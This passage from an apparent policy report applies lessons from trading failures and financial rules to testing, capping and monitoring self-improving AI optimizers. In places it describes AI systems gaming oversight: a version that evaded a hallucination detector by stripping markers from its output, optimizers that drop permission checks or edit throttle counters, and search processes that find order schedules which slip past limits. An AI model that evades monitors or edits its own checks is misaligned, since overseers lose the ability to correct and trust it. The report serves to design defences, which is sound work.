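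SMARS contained a function called Power Peg. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left it on its servers, where other code could still call it. A counter had tracked how many shares of each parent order had traded and stopped Power Peg from sending more child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter earlier in the code so that another application could use it. This disconnected the counter from Power Peg, but Knight did not retest the function.

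In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg, and they activated the new code with the same flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had previously activated Power Peg. On 27 July Knight began installing the code on eight servers, a few at a time, but a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation, and nobody noticed that the eighth server still had Power Peg instead of the new code.

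The first signs of the error were 97 emails that an internal system sent to a group of Knight staff from about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August. The emails referred to SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30.

Seven servers then handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer counted the shares already traded and so kept sending child orders. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders were complete but did not tell SMARS. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to millions of child orders and over 4 million executions, involving more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares in some companies and sold about $3.15 billion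 in others, and it lost more than $460 million on these positions. Its trading also moved market prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against Knight in its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule. Knight also lacked limits that would have blocked the orders, but the SEC found that basic change control might have been enough to prevent them. A second person checking the installation could have found the missed server. Retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have shown that the counter no longer worked, and monitoring the emails could have revealed the fault before the market opened.

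The 2005 change would have been easy to misjudge even under a careful policy. Power Peg was idle and sending no orders, so a firm that compared Power Peg's live orders before and after moving the counter would have found no change. A rule based on the kind of edit, such as the first row of ESMA's list, would have been more likely to prompt a test.

A self-improving optimizer could easily collect dormant code like this. The Darwin Gödel Machine adds one feature at a time, and an old tool may stay in the program after a later version stops using it. Another version may then call the tool again, or reuse its name for something else, as Knight's programmers did with the flag. Retesting therefore needs to cover everything the program can still call. Deleting unused code is simpler, provided somebody checks that it is gone from every copy.

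### Rolling back a change

Knight had no procedure for responding to an incident like this. Its technology staff looked for the fault while the system was still sending orders. In one attempt to fix it, they uninstalled the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This made the problem worse, because incoming orders with the reused flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

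A rollback is a change to a running system, and it can need testing as much as the change it reverses. Knight's staff reasonably guessed that the newest change had caused the problem, and they undid it, which is usually sensible. The old code they restored had presumably been harmless in July because no incoming orders were activating it, but by 1 August customers' orders carried the flag that did. Knight had never tested the old code with those orders.

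An optimizer that keeps every version can easily restore old code, but the program may also depend on stored notes, installed tools, access rights and a particular underlying model. Suppose version 31 starts saving shortcuts in a memory file and adds a check that screens each shortcut before use. If the developer goes back to version 30, which reads the same file but lacks the check, the old program may use shortcuts that the new one would have rejected, even if both versions passed their own tests.

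A safer procedure is to stop the program, then restore a complete snapshot, including its memory, tools, access rights and model. The snapshot should come from a version that passed its tests, which may be several versions back. The developer should test it under current conditions before restarting, and could rehearse the procedure each time a new version is approved for use. Knight could not stop without interrupting its customers' trading, and the SEC found that Knight's staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Stopping an optimizer in a sandbox, by contrast, loses little more than computing time.

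Repairs can also be too narrow. In October 2011 Knight ran a weekend test with artificial data, and on Monday one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using that data to generate live quotes. The error cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems had adequate protection against erroneous orders. An optimizer that reads the log of one failed task and writes one feature to fix it is making a similarly narrow repair. After a serious failure, the new tests should cover more than the case that failed.

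### Small changes that add up

ESMA warns firms that small recalibrations, if nobody tracks them, can add up to a material change in a model's output that the firm has never tested. It gives this warning in its guidance on testing and in its guidance on AI, but does not give a threshold or a method for detecting the problem. Whether a firm detects such a change depends largely on which earlier version it uses for comparison.

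Suppose a developer runs each version of a program on the same 10,000 situations and counts the decisions that differ from an earlier version's. Each rewrite changes 50 decisions, and the developer retests the program when the count reaches 200. If the developer compares each version with the one just before it, the count is always 50 and no rewrite triggers a test. If the developer compares each version with the last one tested, the count rises by 50 with each rewrite and the fourth triggers a test, as long as each rewrite changes different decisions.

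Overlap between rewrites delays the test. If each rewrite alters a random 0.5 per cent of decisions, the expected share altered at least once after *k* rewrites is

1 − (1 − 0.005)^*k*

which is 1.99 per cent after four rewrites and 2.48 per cent after five, so the fifth would typically trigger the test. After 80 rewrites in a single line of descent, the share would be 33 per cent, or 40 per cent with no overlap. A developer who compared each version only with its parent would have tested none of this.

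In the extreme case, every rewrite alters the same 50 decisions. The share of decisions changed then never exceeds 0.5 per cent, even against the last tested version, but those decisions may have changed a great deal. If they set the program's spending limit for a task, and each rewrite raises that limit by 10 per cent, a limit of $100 becomes $673 after 20 rewrites. The developer therefore needs to track how much decisions change as well as how many change.

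Comparing each new version with the last tested one also keeps testing manageable. In the example without overlap, 80 rewrites lead to 20 tests. But the pass mark has to stay fixed, because otherwise small declines in safety could pass each time and add up over the 20 tests.

Any threshold for retesting also favors edits that stay below it. If only larger edits have to wait for a test, the loop will get through more small edits than large ones in the same time, even if nothing in the program aims to avoid the test. Trading has a similar problem, because a trader could split a blocked order into pieces small enough to pass. ESMA expects firms to check the total of the pieces as well as each piece, and a developer can do the same with edits.

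### What a 2 per cent change in behaviour could mean

A trading firm can give the 2 per cent figure a fairly clear meaning. It can replay a day of recorded market data through the old and new versions of its program and count the orders that differ in price, quantity or timing. A general-purpose program might write an essay and then reorganize a database, so its developer must first decide what to count.

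If a program had to be tested again whenever the wording of its answers changed, almost every new version would need testing. Comparing total test scores instead would miss too many changes. On a test of 100 tasks, a new version might fail 5 that its parent solved and solve 5 that its parent failed, which would leave the score the same although 10 per cent of the results had changed. Comparing results task by task would reveal those changes, but not how the program reached each result. Two versions may make the same repair, one by working on the file and the other by downloading somebody else's solution from the internet.

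The closest equivalent to counting orders is counting a program's actions, such as commands, network requests and uses of access rights. The developer can record these actions outside the program and compare two versions on the same task. But the count gives equal weight to reading a file and deleting a backup.

Language models' behaviour also varies from run to run. If the same version behaves differently in 3 per cent of situations when the developer runs it twice, a 2 per cent threshold would trigger a retest of a program that nobody had changed. The developer would first have to measure this ordinary variation and then look for differences beyond it. Even without such variation, the developer would need a sample of about 5,000 situations to distinguish a change in 2 per cent of situations from a change in 1.5 per cent. With a sample of that size, chance typically shifts the estimate by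 0.2 of a percentage point.

The largest weakness of a percentage is that it barely reflects changes in rare situations. Suppose 1 situation in 10,000 is a request to switch off logging. If the old version always refused and the new one always agrees, the program's behaviour has changed by 0.01 per cent. A percentage is therefore better suited to routine conduct. Any change should trigger a test if it affects conduct that oversight depends on, such as obeying a halt command, keeping logs and staying within access rights.

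European product rules tend to focus on risk rather than the amount of change. According to CERRE, draft guidance on the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, assesses updates by whether they create new ways to attack a product or change the likelihood or impact of known risks. CERRE would allow numerical thresholds for AI where feasible, but only to support such criteria. The EU's general guide to product rules also lets manufacturers skip tests on aspects of a product that a change does not affect. That would save an optimizer's developer a lot of work, but the developer would have to know what a change affects, and Knight got this wrong in 2005.

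### Approving a range of changes in advance

A regulator can also approve a set of future changes together with the original product. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices that use AI. Under its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer submits a plan with three parts: the modifications it intends to make, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission for each one. The guidance also sets out when a modification still needs a new submission, and includes a flowchart for deciding (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

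The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems, a category that includes AI used in recruitment and some safety components. Article 43(4), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, requires a provider to repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification. This assessment checks that a system meets the law's requirements. For systems that continue to learn in use, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it at the time of the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation. The explanatory text in the European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the first assessment must have covered these changes.

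There is little experience with the European provision so far. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, left Article 43(4) unchanged but postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. Trading algorithms are not currently on the high-risk list. An optimizer that runs only in a developer's sandbox would probably fall under the Act's exemption for research and development before release. For self-improving programs, Article 43(4) is therefore more useful as a design to copy than as a rule already in force.

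The main difficulty is deciding how wide a range to approve. CERRE observes that providers have a strategic choice here, because a broad first assessment leaves fewer later changes to reassess. Under a narrow plan, an optimizer would constantly need new approval, but approving a very broad plan would mean little because nobody can test every program it permits. General-purpose systems pose a further problem because they usually have no first assessment tied to a defined purpose, and so no baseline for judging later changes.

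Changes within an approved plan can also cause problems in other systems. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first supplier recalibrates its system on newer data, as its plan allows, and the scores become more accurate for elderly patients. The second system has not changed, but it may perform worse because its supplier validated it on the old scores. Each system may still comply on its own. Similarly, an optimizer might make its logs shorter and clearer and break the monitor that reads them. A plan should list the systems that depend on the program and require tests of those too.

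A plan for an optimizer such as the Darwin Gödel Machine could not have listed the improvements in advance, because the purpose of the run was to find them. It could still have allowed edits to the file-editing tools and prohibited edits to access rights, logging and the evaluator. But in the hallucination experiment, one version evaded the detector by removing markers from its own output, and a plan that allowed changes to the output format might have permitted this. The plan would therefore have to restrict what an edit does as well as which part of the program it changes, and name a test that is not used to guide the search.

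Advance approval should also expire. Otherwise a long series of permitted edits could take the program far from the version the developer first assessed, which is the problem ESMA warns about. The developer could require a full retest after a fixed number of versions, or once the total change since the last tested version reaches a threshold.

### Whether financial rules assume static algorithms

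Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) argue in *The Agentic Regulator* that current financial frameworks for model risk, the risk of relying on a faulty model, assume static, well-specified algorithms that are validated once. AI systems that learn continuously and develop unexpected behaviour do not fit these assumptions, and Kurshan and colleagues consider periodic reviews too slow to solve the problem. Aldridge, An and colleagues (2026) also find in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* that adaptive algorithms complicate traditional validation.

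Kurshan and colleagues propose continuous oversight in four layers. Modules beside each model would monitor it and could slow or isolate it within milliseconds. The firm would combine reports from all its models, regulators would run agents that look for patterns across firms, and independent auditors would check the system from outside. Their case study is spoofing, in which a trader tries to move prices by placing orders it does not intend to execute. In earlier simulations, a program that aimed only to maximize profit learned to spoof, and another program trained against a spoofing detector eventually learned to trade without spoofing. These results support some of the individual modules, but the case study does not test the four layers together. For an optimizer, the modules beside the model would also have to be kept where the program cannot edit them.

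The criticism is aimed mainly at guidance on model risk that US banking regulators issued in 2011 and have since withdrawn, so it applies less directly to algorithmic trading rules. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the three agencies involved, announced a replacement in April that leaves out generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. The agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of both. They have therefore conceded part of the criticism, but the new guidance does not fill the gap.

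RTS 6 provides for program changes through its rules on updates, change records and retesting. Article 9 also requires firms to validate their trading algorithms every year, even if nobody has changed them. These rules seem to assume that somebody can tell which changes matter, and that a firm can finish testing one version before it needs to run the next. Both assumptions are less likely to hold for a self-improving optimizer. Yang and colleagues define self-improvement as cumulative, so an optimizer makes progress through the same accumulation that ESMA tells firms to guard against.

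An optimizer is easier to control in one respect than a trading model that learns continuously, because each version is a separate program that the developer can store, compare and run again. The developer can also keep one approved version in use while the optimizer goes on producing candidates in the sandbox. A candidate then has to pass the tests and wait for approval only if it is going to replace the approved version, which meanwhile falls behind the best candidate. This arrangement isn't possible if the program in use rewrites itself, for example when an agent edits its own instructions in the middle of a job. The developer then has to hold each edit until the tests are finished, or let an untested version run within limits that the program cannot change.

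## Limits on what the program can do

Testing will miss some faults, so trading firms also cap what an algorithm can do once it is running. They set some of these limits before deployment and check others each time the algorithm produces an order. Caps work regardless of how good the last test was, which makes them attractive for an AI program that may change faster than anyone can test it.

### The limits in RTS 6

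Under Article 8, a firm must set limits before it deploys an algorithm on the following: the number of financial instruments the algorithm trades; the price, value and number of its orders; the positions its strategy can build up; and the number of venues it sends orders to. The European Commission lets the firm choose the figures. If a firm builds an algorithm to trade 20 British shares on one exchange, it can set the limits at 20 instruments and one venue. If a fault then makes the algorithm buy oil futures as well, it will breach a limit, however small the orders are.

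Article 15 of RTS 6 adds controls that apply as orders are entered. The last column gives illustrative examples.

| Control | What it does | A fault it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Blocks or cancels orders outside a set price range, for each order and over a period of time | An offer to pay $200 for a $20 share |
| Maximum order value | Blocks orders worth an unusually large amount | An order for $6 million that should have been for $6,000 |
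| Maximum order volume | Blocks orders for an unusually large quantity | An order for 3 million shares priced at a few cents each, whose total value looks ordinary |
| Maximum message limit | Caps how many orders, changes and cancellations the firm sends | A loop that places and cancels the same order |
| Throttle | Counts how often a strategy has run, then disables the system until a designated employee re-enables it | A strategy that restarts each time it finishes |
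| Market and credit limits | Cap the losses and debts the firm could face | Thousands of ordinary orders that add up to more than the firm can afford |

The firm must base its market and credit limits on factors including its capital, strategy, risk tolerance and experience, such as how long it has traded with algorithms and how much it relies on outside vendors. It must adjust the limits as prices and liquidity change, because a million dollars of a heavily traded share is much easier to sell than the same amount of a rarely traded one.

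Article 15 allows a firm to release an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the release, and a designated person must authorize it.

### Hard blocks, soft blocks and sliced orders

ESMA reads Article 15 of RTS 6 as requiring hard blocks and strongly recommends soft blocks as well, although RTS 6 uses neither term. A trader may not override a hard block, even with a colleague's consent. The firm has to review the limit thoroughly before changing it, and its risk and compliance staff have to take part in any change.

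Soft blocks have lower thresholds and warn the trader that an order is close to a limit. ESMA recommends that dismissing the warning should take some effort, such as retyping the order's details. Several soft blocks in a row should also alert the staff who monitor trading.

Traders could get around a hard block by slicing orders, but a firm can't simply ban slicing, because it is normal practice. Suppose a fund manager who wants 60,000 shares types 600,000 by mistake. The algorithm splits this parent order into 2,000 child orders of 300 shares, and each one passes its check. A limit on the parent order would catch the mistake.

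Conversely, the parent order may be correct while the algorithm that slices it fails to stop at 60,000, as happened at Knight Capital. ESMA therefore expects firms to limit both the parent order and each child order, and to check the running total of the child orders against the parent.

### Rate, delay and size

The $720 million error in the SEC's example is the product of three numbers: 1,000 orders a second, two minutes before anyone notices, and $6,000 an order. In general,

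exposure = rate × detection delay × size per action

Each control in Article 15 affects a different part of this formula. A message limit of 100 orders a second would cut the exposure to $72 million. Noticing the fault after 10 seconds would cut it to $60 million. A maximum order value of $10,000 would not reduce it, since every order is below that value. A credit limit of $10 million on the running total would stop the algorithm after 1,666 orders, in less than two seconds, regardless of how long the fault took to detect.

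The running total is therefore the most valuable limit in this example, and the others mostly guard against mistakes it would catch late or miss. For instance, a single order at an absurd price can do damage while the total is still small.

Different factors cause different failures. Knight's executions averaged about 100 shares, and the damage came from the rate of trading and the delay in stopping it. At Citigroup ten years later, the error was in the size of the order.

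### The Citigroup error

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading business meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created a basket of orders worth $444 billion. According to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA)'s *Final Notice* (2024), the trader had typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. The order system treated this as 58 million units of a share index, each worth about $7,684. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the largest financial firms, fined the business a total of £61.6 million.

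The trader checked the size of the basket, but in the only field that was wrong. That field showed the quantity multiplied by the index price. Because the price feed was down, the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see.

The system then produced 711 warnings in a single pop-up window that showed 18 lines at a time. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that 65 of them were hard blocks and the rest were soft. The trader overrode all the soft warnings without scrolling down, then clicked "OK" in a second window that gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion.

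| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks at order entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the algorithmic trading system, because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Sent to the trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended by other controls after they began to execute | 242 | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled the rest | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

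Citigroup lost $48 million, and a broad index of European shares fell just over 4 per cent within five minutes of the first sales. The algorithm was designed to spread its sales over the day, which is one reason the damage was not much worse. In the 14 minutes before the trader cancelled the orders, it had sold less than 1 per cent of what it had received.

The hard blocks worked as designed, but they applied to each order separately. Each order could be worth up to $2 billion, so a basket of 349 orders could have totalled almost $700 billion without being blocked. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the value of a whole basket since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022. The London desk had only a soft block, at $100 million, and on the day it could not display the basket's value because of the missing price data. The FCA concluded that a hard block like New York's would have cancelled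 every order. But New York's limit was 69 times what the trader meant to sell, so a $3 billion error would still have passed.

Another control suspended trading in a share if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5 to 15 per cent in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it again until after the error. At 15 per cent, the control suspended eight orders. Citigroup put the threshold back to 5 per cent four days after the incident, cut the limit on a single order from $2 billion to $250 million and added the basket block in London.

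Staff missed chances to shorten the delay. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and that team's email arrived 20 minutes after the trader had found the mistake. The PRA also criticized Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time without following an order through all of them. Such a test could have revealed the gaps between their controls.

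### What supervisors have found since

In 2024, ESMA and national authorities followed up on the crash, which had affected Nordic and other markets, by examining firms' pre-trade controls. Most firms had built the controls into their trading and risk management, but their practices differed, and ESMA found that they were not always robust.

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found that all ten firms it covered, which trade with their own money, had adequate pre-trade controls. But some firms had not recorded who owned which control, and some compliance staff had a weak understanding of how the controls worked. The FCA used attestations, which are formal confirmations from a firm, to make sure that two of the ten made progress, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

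These results are encouraging but don't measure how well the limits work. The FCA started from firms' self-assessments, and a desk like Citigroup's in 2022 might also have had a respectable list of controls. Neither regulator published figures on how often a limit had stopped a real error. Errors usually become public only if no hard block stops them, so the known cases probably make the limits look worse than they are. ESMA now expects firms to record how often each control is triggered and to use the figures when they revise that control.

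The FCA also found that firms deployed algorithms slowly and in phases. Some began with small pilot trades in the live market and examined them closely. Many treated an established algorithm as new when they moved it to another market. An AI developer could likewise start each version it approves under tight limits and loosen them as that version builds a record.

### Caps for a self-improving optimizer

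The closest counterparts to these limits are caps on an optimizer's resources and access. The Darwin Gödel Machine's sandbox already had some simple caps.

| What the developer caps | How the cap could work | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | A fixed amount of processor time per version and per run | A more efficient version does more with the same amount |
| Spending | A prepaid balance for outside services | Actions that cost nothing |
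| Network access | A list of permitted addresses and a limit on data sent | Misuse of a permitted address |
| Copies | A maximum number running at once | Copies on machines the developer does not control |
| Permissions | Separate access to each file store, account and tool | Harmful combinations of permitted actions |
| Self-modifications | A throttle that stops the loop after a set number of new versions | A single edit with large effects |

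The cap on copies deserves special care because copying raises the rate in the exposure formula while the fault continues. Suppose a faulty program takes one action a second and nobody notices for an hour. One copy takes 3,600 actions. If the number of copies doubles every ten minutes, reaching 32 for the last ten minutes, they take 37,800 actions in total. Trading algorithms do not normally multiply, so the SEC's calculation could treat the rate as constant.

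The throttle is the closest match to an existing rule. Article 15 requires a trading system to be disabled after a set number of repeated executions, even if all of them were profitable, until a designated employee re-enables it. A developer could pause an optimizer after every ten new versions. The Darwin Gödel Machine's run of 80 versions in two weeks would then have paused about every two days. At each pause, a person would compare the latest version with the last one tested, read the record of blocked actions and decide whether to continue.

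The throttle's counter has to be kept outside the program. If it is part of the code that the optimizer rewrites, a new version may restart it from zero or lose it, much as Knight's programmers disconnected theirs. Only the person responsible should be able to reset the count.

Resetting can also become a habit. A manager who has approved seven pauses without finding a problem may well click through the eighth, as the Citigroup trader did with the soft warnings. To make this less likely, the software could apply ESMA's advice on soft blocks by requiring the manager to enter the number of changed files or describe the largest change before the loop starts again.

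A throttle counts edits regardless of their size, just as a message limit applies regardless of the value of orders. The developer could also cap the size of each edit, but size is a poor guide to an edit's effects. A cap might allow a one-line edit that removes a permission check and block a thousand-line edit that only renames variables.

### Harm without a unit

Trading firms can use money as a common, if imperfect, unit for their limits. Under RTS 6, firms set position limits for derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else) in whatever units suit the instrument. But a firm can usually estimate how much money it could lose on a set of positions, and use that estimate to decide how much capital to hold.

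Code has no such figure. Deleting a company's only backup may take one short command and almost no computing, while a large simulation may use thousands of dollars of processor time and harm nobody. A cap on computing or spending is worth having because it limits the developer's bill, but that bill is only loosely related to the harm the program could do to others.

Separate caps for separate things, like those Article 15 uses for price, value, volume and messages, seem safer than a single cap on total risk. A developer could try to create a single unit of risk by giving each kind of action a number of points and capping the total. Sending an email might count as 1 point, changing a password as 20 and deleting a database as 500. But these numbers would be guesses, and an optimizer searching for whatever raises its score within its limits would tend to find actions that the developer had given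 too few points. Actions that nobody can undo could require a person's approval every time.

Adding up actions works in trading because 200 purchases of the same share amount to one large purchase. An AI program's actions can combine in ways that a total does not capture. Suppose a program is allowed to read customer records, write summaries and publish pages on the company's website. None of these actions breaches a limit, but together they can put private data on the internet. To catch this, the gate would have to track where the data came from and what the program did with it.

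### Small orders in TradeGauntlet

*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested controls on trading agents in a simulated market and provides evidence on what a limit on total quantity catches and misses. One gate checked each order separately and rejected any that was more than twice the quantity usually on offer at the best price. A second gate added a cap on the total quantity of the agent's waiting orders.

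The first test of the gates used a scripted program that placed six orders of 10 lots each (a lot is a standard quantity) to move the price, traded on the other side and cancelled what was left. The first gate would have rejected a single order of 60 lots but accepted all six of these. In 40 simulated sessions, the program made money every time under that gate and lost money every time under the cap on the total. These results depend on an assumption about how strongly the simulated price reacts to waiting orders, but the first gate would accept the split orders whatever the assumption, because it checks each order alone.

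Nandi and colleagues then replaced the script with automated searches. Each tried 80 order schedules, the same number as there were versions in the Darwin Gödel Machine's run, and kept changes that raised the gain without triggering an alert. The searches selected 24 schedules, none of which set off any of the rules for suspicious trading in 2,400 new simulated sessions. The cap on the total still reduced how much such schedules could gain. Nandi and colleagues compared the best results from several searches and estimated the reduction at roughly 40 per cent, or 60 per cent or more with a cap half as large. They treat these figures as descriptive because they picked the best schedules after seeing the test scores. The tighter cap also shut two legitimate high-volume traders out of the market almost completely.

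Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused in all 240 rounds when asked to design evasive schedules, but the numerical search found them anyway. The same could happen in a self-improving optimizer. The model that writes the edits may refuse to write one meant to get around a limit, while the selection process still keeps an edit that happens to do so.

In the main experiment, Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 were given legitimate tasks over 1,680 sessions. Every alert in these sessions was for a self-match, in which an agent's new order trades with its own waiting order. With only the task instructions and no gate, Sonnet self-matched in 10 of 30 market-making sessions. A one-sentence reminder about conduct reduced that to 2 of 30. The gates reduced it to zero, but also reduced Sonnet's completed two-sided trading by about 15 per cent.

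Most of that cost came from the simpler rules. Of the 89 orders the gate rejected, 63 broke a rule against quoting at too many prices, 16 would have been self-matches and only 9 breached the cap on the total. An AI developer may find the same, and should record which limit blocked each action before loosening all the limits.

The count of zero alerts is also less informative than it looks, because the gates reject any order that would match one of the agent's own, so the alert can never go off. Similarly, an optimizer that never exceeds its network limit may have stopped trying to, or may be trying a thousand times a day. The developer can tell which from the record of blocked attempts, and should compare that record across versions.

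### More capable versions under the same limits

A self-improving program can learn to do more with the same resources, so a cap on resources does not cap what it can do. When OpenAI's model cut the cost of serving its products by 20 per cent, the same budget could pay for 25 per cent more work. Limits on access have the same weakness. With the same permission to edit a codebase, the best version of the Darwin Gödel Machine solved two and a half times as many repair tasks as the first. If a program gets better at finding security flaws, permissions that were harmless in the first week may be dangerous in the third.

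Trading firms face a milder version of this problem, because markets change while a limit stays fixed. Citigroup's price threshold suited March 2020 but was wrong by 2022. ESMA expects firms to recalibrate their controls often enough to keep up, and considers it good practice to measure how their own orders affect the market and adjust during the day. It also tells firms to account for the risks of using AI to generate the signals their algorithms trade on.

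An optimizer's developer would need to tie the caps to measured ability and review them, usually to tighten them, whenever a version does much better at something dangerous. RTS 6 requires firms to take their experience into account when they set market and credit limits, and a long record of safe trading is a reasonable argument for higher limits. A new version of an optimizer inherits its parent's permissions unless somebody removes them, but the parent's good record is weaker evidence about a program with different code.

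### Limits inside or outside the program

ESMA advises firms to hard-code the parameters of hard blocks where possible, which means writing the limits into the algorithm itself. This makes sense in trading because the person most likely to get round a limit is a trader in a hurry, who can change a setting on a screen much more easily than the algorithm's code. The firm's programmers control the code, and they have to test and record their changes.

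For a program that edits its own code, the advice reverses, because the next version can rewrite any limit inside the program. This can happen without any intention to escape. A permission check takes time and sometimes stops a task from finishing, so a version without the check may score higher, and the loop will then keep it. The principle behind ESMA's advice, that a limit should sit where whoever it restrains cannot change it, still holds, but for an optimizer it means putting the limit outside the program.

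Many of the firms that the FCA reviewed run their pre-trade controls on an internal server, and an order that breaches a control cannot leave the firm's gateway. An AI developer could send every command, network request and installation through a similar gateway. The gateway would hold the passwords and keys for outside systems, because a program with its own keys could bypass it.

An outside gateway also reduces testing. ESMA expects a firm to test its controls before deployment, after a risk event and, if the controls are built into an algorithm, after any major change to the code that governs them. If the limits were inside an optimizer, every new version could require another test. A separate gateway does not change when the optimizer does, but the developer still has to check that each version's actions reach it in a form the gateway can process.

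A second copy of the limits inside the program can still be useful as a soft block, though the developer shouldn't count it as protection. A program that can read its budget can plan within it and will waste less time on actions that the gateway would reject.

### Simulated crashes and agents without outside limits

Builders of language-model traders have often left out limits enforced outside the model. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, examined 15 academic designs, seven of which had published code. None of the seven enforced a limit on positions or losses outside the language model. In one, the only loss limit was a field that the model filled in on its own report. The paper for another described a risk agent and a loss limit, but the code contained neither. These research prototypes do not send orders themselves, so the missing limits become dangerous when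 somebody connects one to a brokerage account.

To find out what harm the missing limits could cause, Wang and Saxena gave three models a position of 300 shares and showed them a range of market situations, some with an unsourced headline about a regulatory investigation. When shown the headline, two models sold every time and the third sold in 77 per cent of cases. They nearly always sold the whole position. Wang and Saxena then put hundreds of simulated agents that decided in these proportions into a market for one share priced at $100.

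The agents faced a fake headline, a large sale by another trader and a crash that began elsewhere. Two of the controls operated without input from the model. One froze new orders for ten minutes after the price fell unusually sharply within a minute. The other capped each agent's position at 300 shares and stopped the agent from trading once it had lost 3 per cent. The table shows the average maximum fall in price, in per cent, with 400 agents based on the DeepSeek model.

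| Condition | Fake headline | Large sale | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Agents without controls | 9.6 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Position and loss limits | 3.6 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| Automatic freeze | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Both | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |

The position and loss limits were least effective when the headline appeared. The agents sold before any of them had lost money, and each held only about $30,000 of shares, which was within its own limit, but 400 of them were selling $12 million within four minutes. The freeze worked better because it responded to the price, which reflected the agents' combined trading. A developer who runs many copies of an optimizer has the same reason to cap their combined activity as well as each copy's.

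These numbers depend on the simulation's settings. In the basic set-up, every agent made a decision once every four minutes. When Wang and Saxena gave the agents different cycles of between one and ten minutes, the headline caused a crash in only 13 per cent of runs with 400 agents, but in 97 per cent with 600. A drawback of the freeze is that it also halted agents when there was no shock, on average 0.6 times an hour for the DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times for agents based on Gemini. The agents in this study and in TradeGauntlet could not edit their own code, so both studies test limits on unpredictable programs, not on programs that rewrite themselves.

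The response to a breach turned out to matter as much as the threshold. Many investors use a stop-loss, an order that sells automatically once the price falls to a set level. When Wang and Saxena replaced the halt with a stop-loss at the same 3 per cent, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, because the first agents to sell pushed the price down far enough to trigger the next agents' orders. Wang and Saxena recommend that a breached limit should stop the agent from trading and leave its position unchanged.

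A developer could make a similar mistake by having a breached cap trigger an automatic clean-up, such as deleting the program's files or restoring an older version on every server. The clean-up would make large changes to a system when people understand it least, and if many copies breached the cap together, they would all make those changes at once. Blocking further actions and waiting for a person is usually safer.

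## Monitoring and emergency stops

An algorithm that buys the wrong share in modest amounts could run all day without breaching any limit, so RTS 6 also requires firms to monitor their algorithms as they trade and to be able to stop them. A self-improving optimizer needs the same supervision, but its monitors have to understand code as well as numbers, and its actions can be harder to reverse than a trade.

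### From alert to decision

Article 16 of RTS 6 requires a firm to monitor all its algorithmic trading in real time for signs of disorder while it is sending orders. The monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of a triggering event, such as an order that sets off a circuit breaker (a trading venue's automatic halt). The firm must then act as soon as possible, if necessary by withdrawing from the market in an orderly way. It must also test whether staff with enough authority can reach one another in an emergency, including outside trading hours.

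The faulty algorithm in the SEC's example enters $6 million of orders a second, so it would enter $30 million before an alert arrived five seconds later. If staff then took a minute to decide whether to stop it and the stop took one more second, the total would be $396 million, with $360 million entered while they were deciding. A faster alert would hardly help this firm. It would gain much more by deciding in advance which alerts trigger an automatic stop, and by letting monitoring staff stop an algorithm without asking anyone. Early warnings are also useless if nobody acts on them, as happened at Knight Capital, where warning emails went unread.

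An optimizer may run several commands a second, so software has to judge them. New versions take longer to produce, about four hours on average for the Darwin Gödel Machine, so a person has time to review each one before it goes into use. In AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), an introduction to monitoring AI systems, an alert can trigger either an automatic safeguard or human review. AISI also cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

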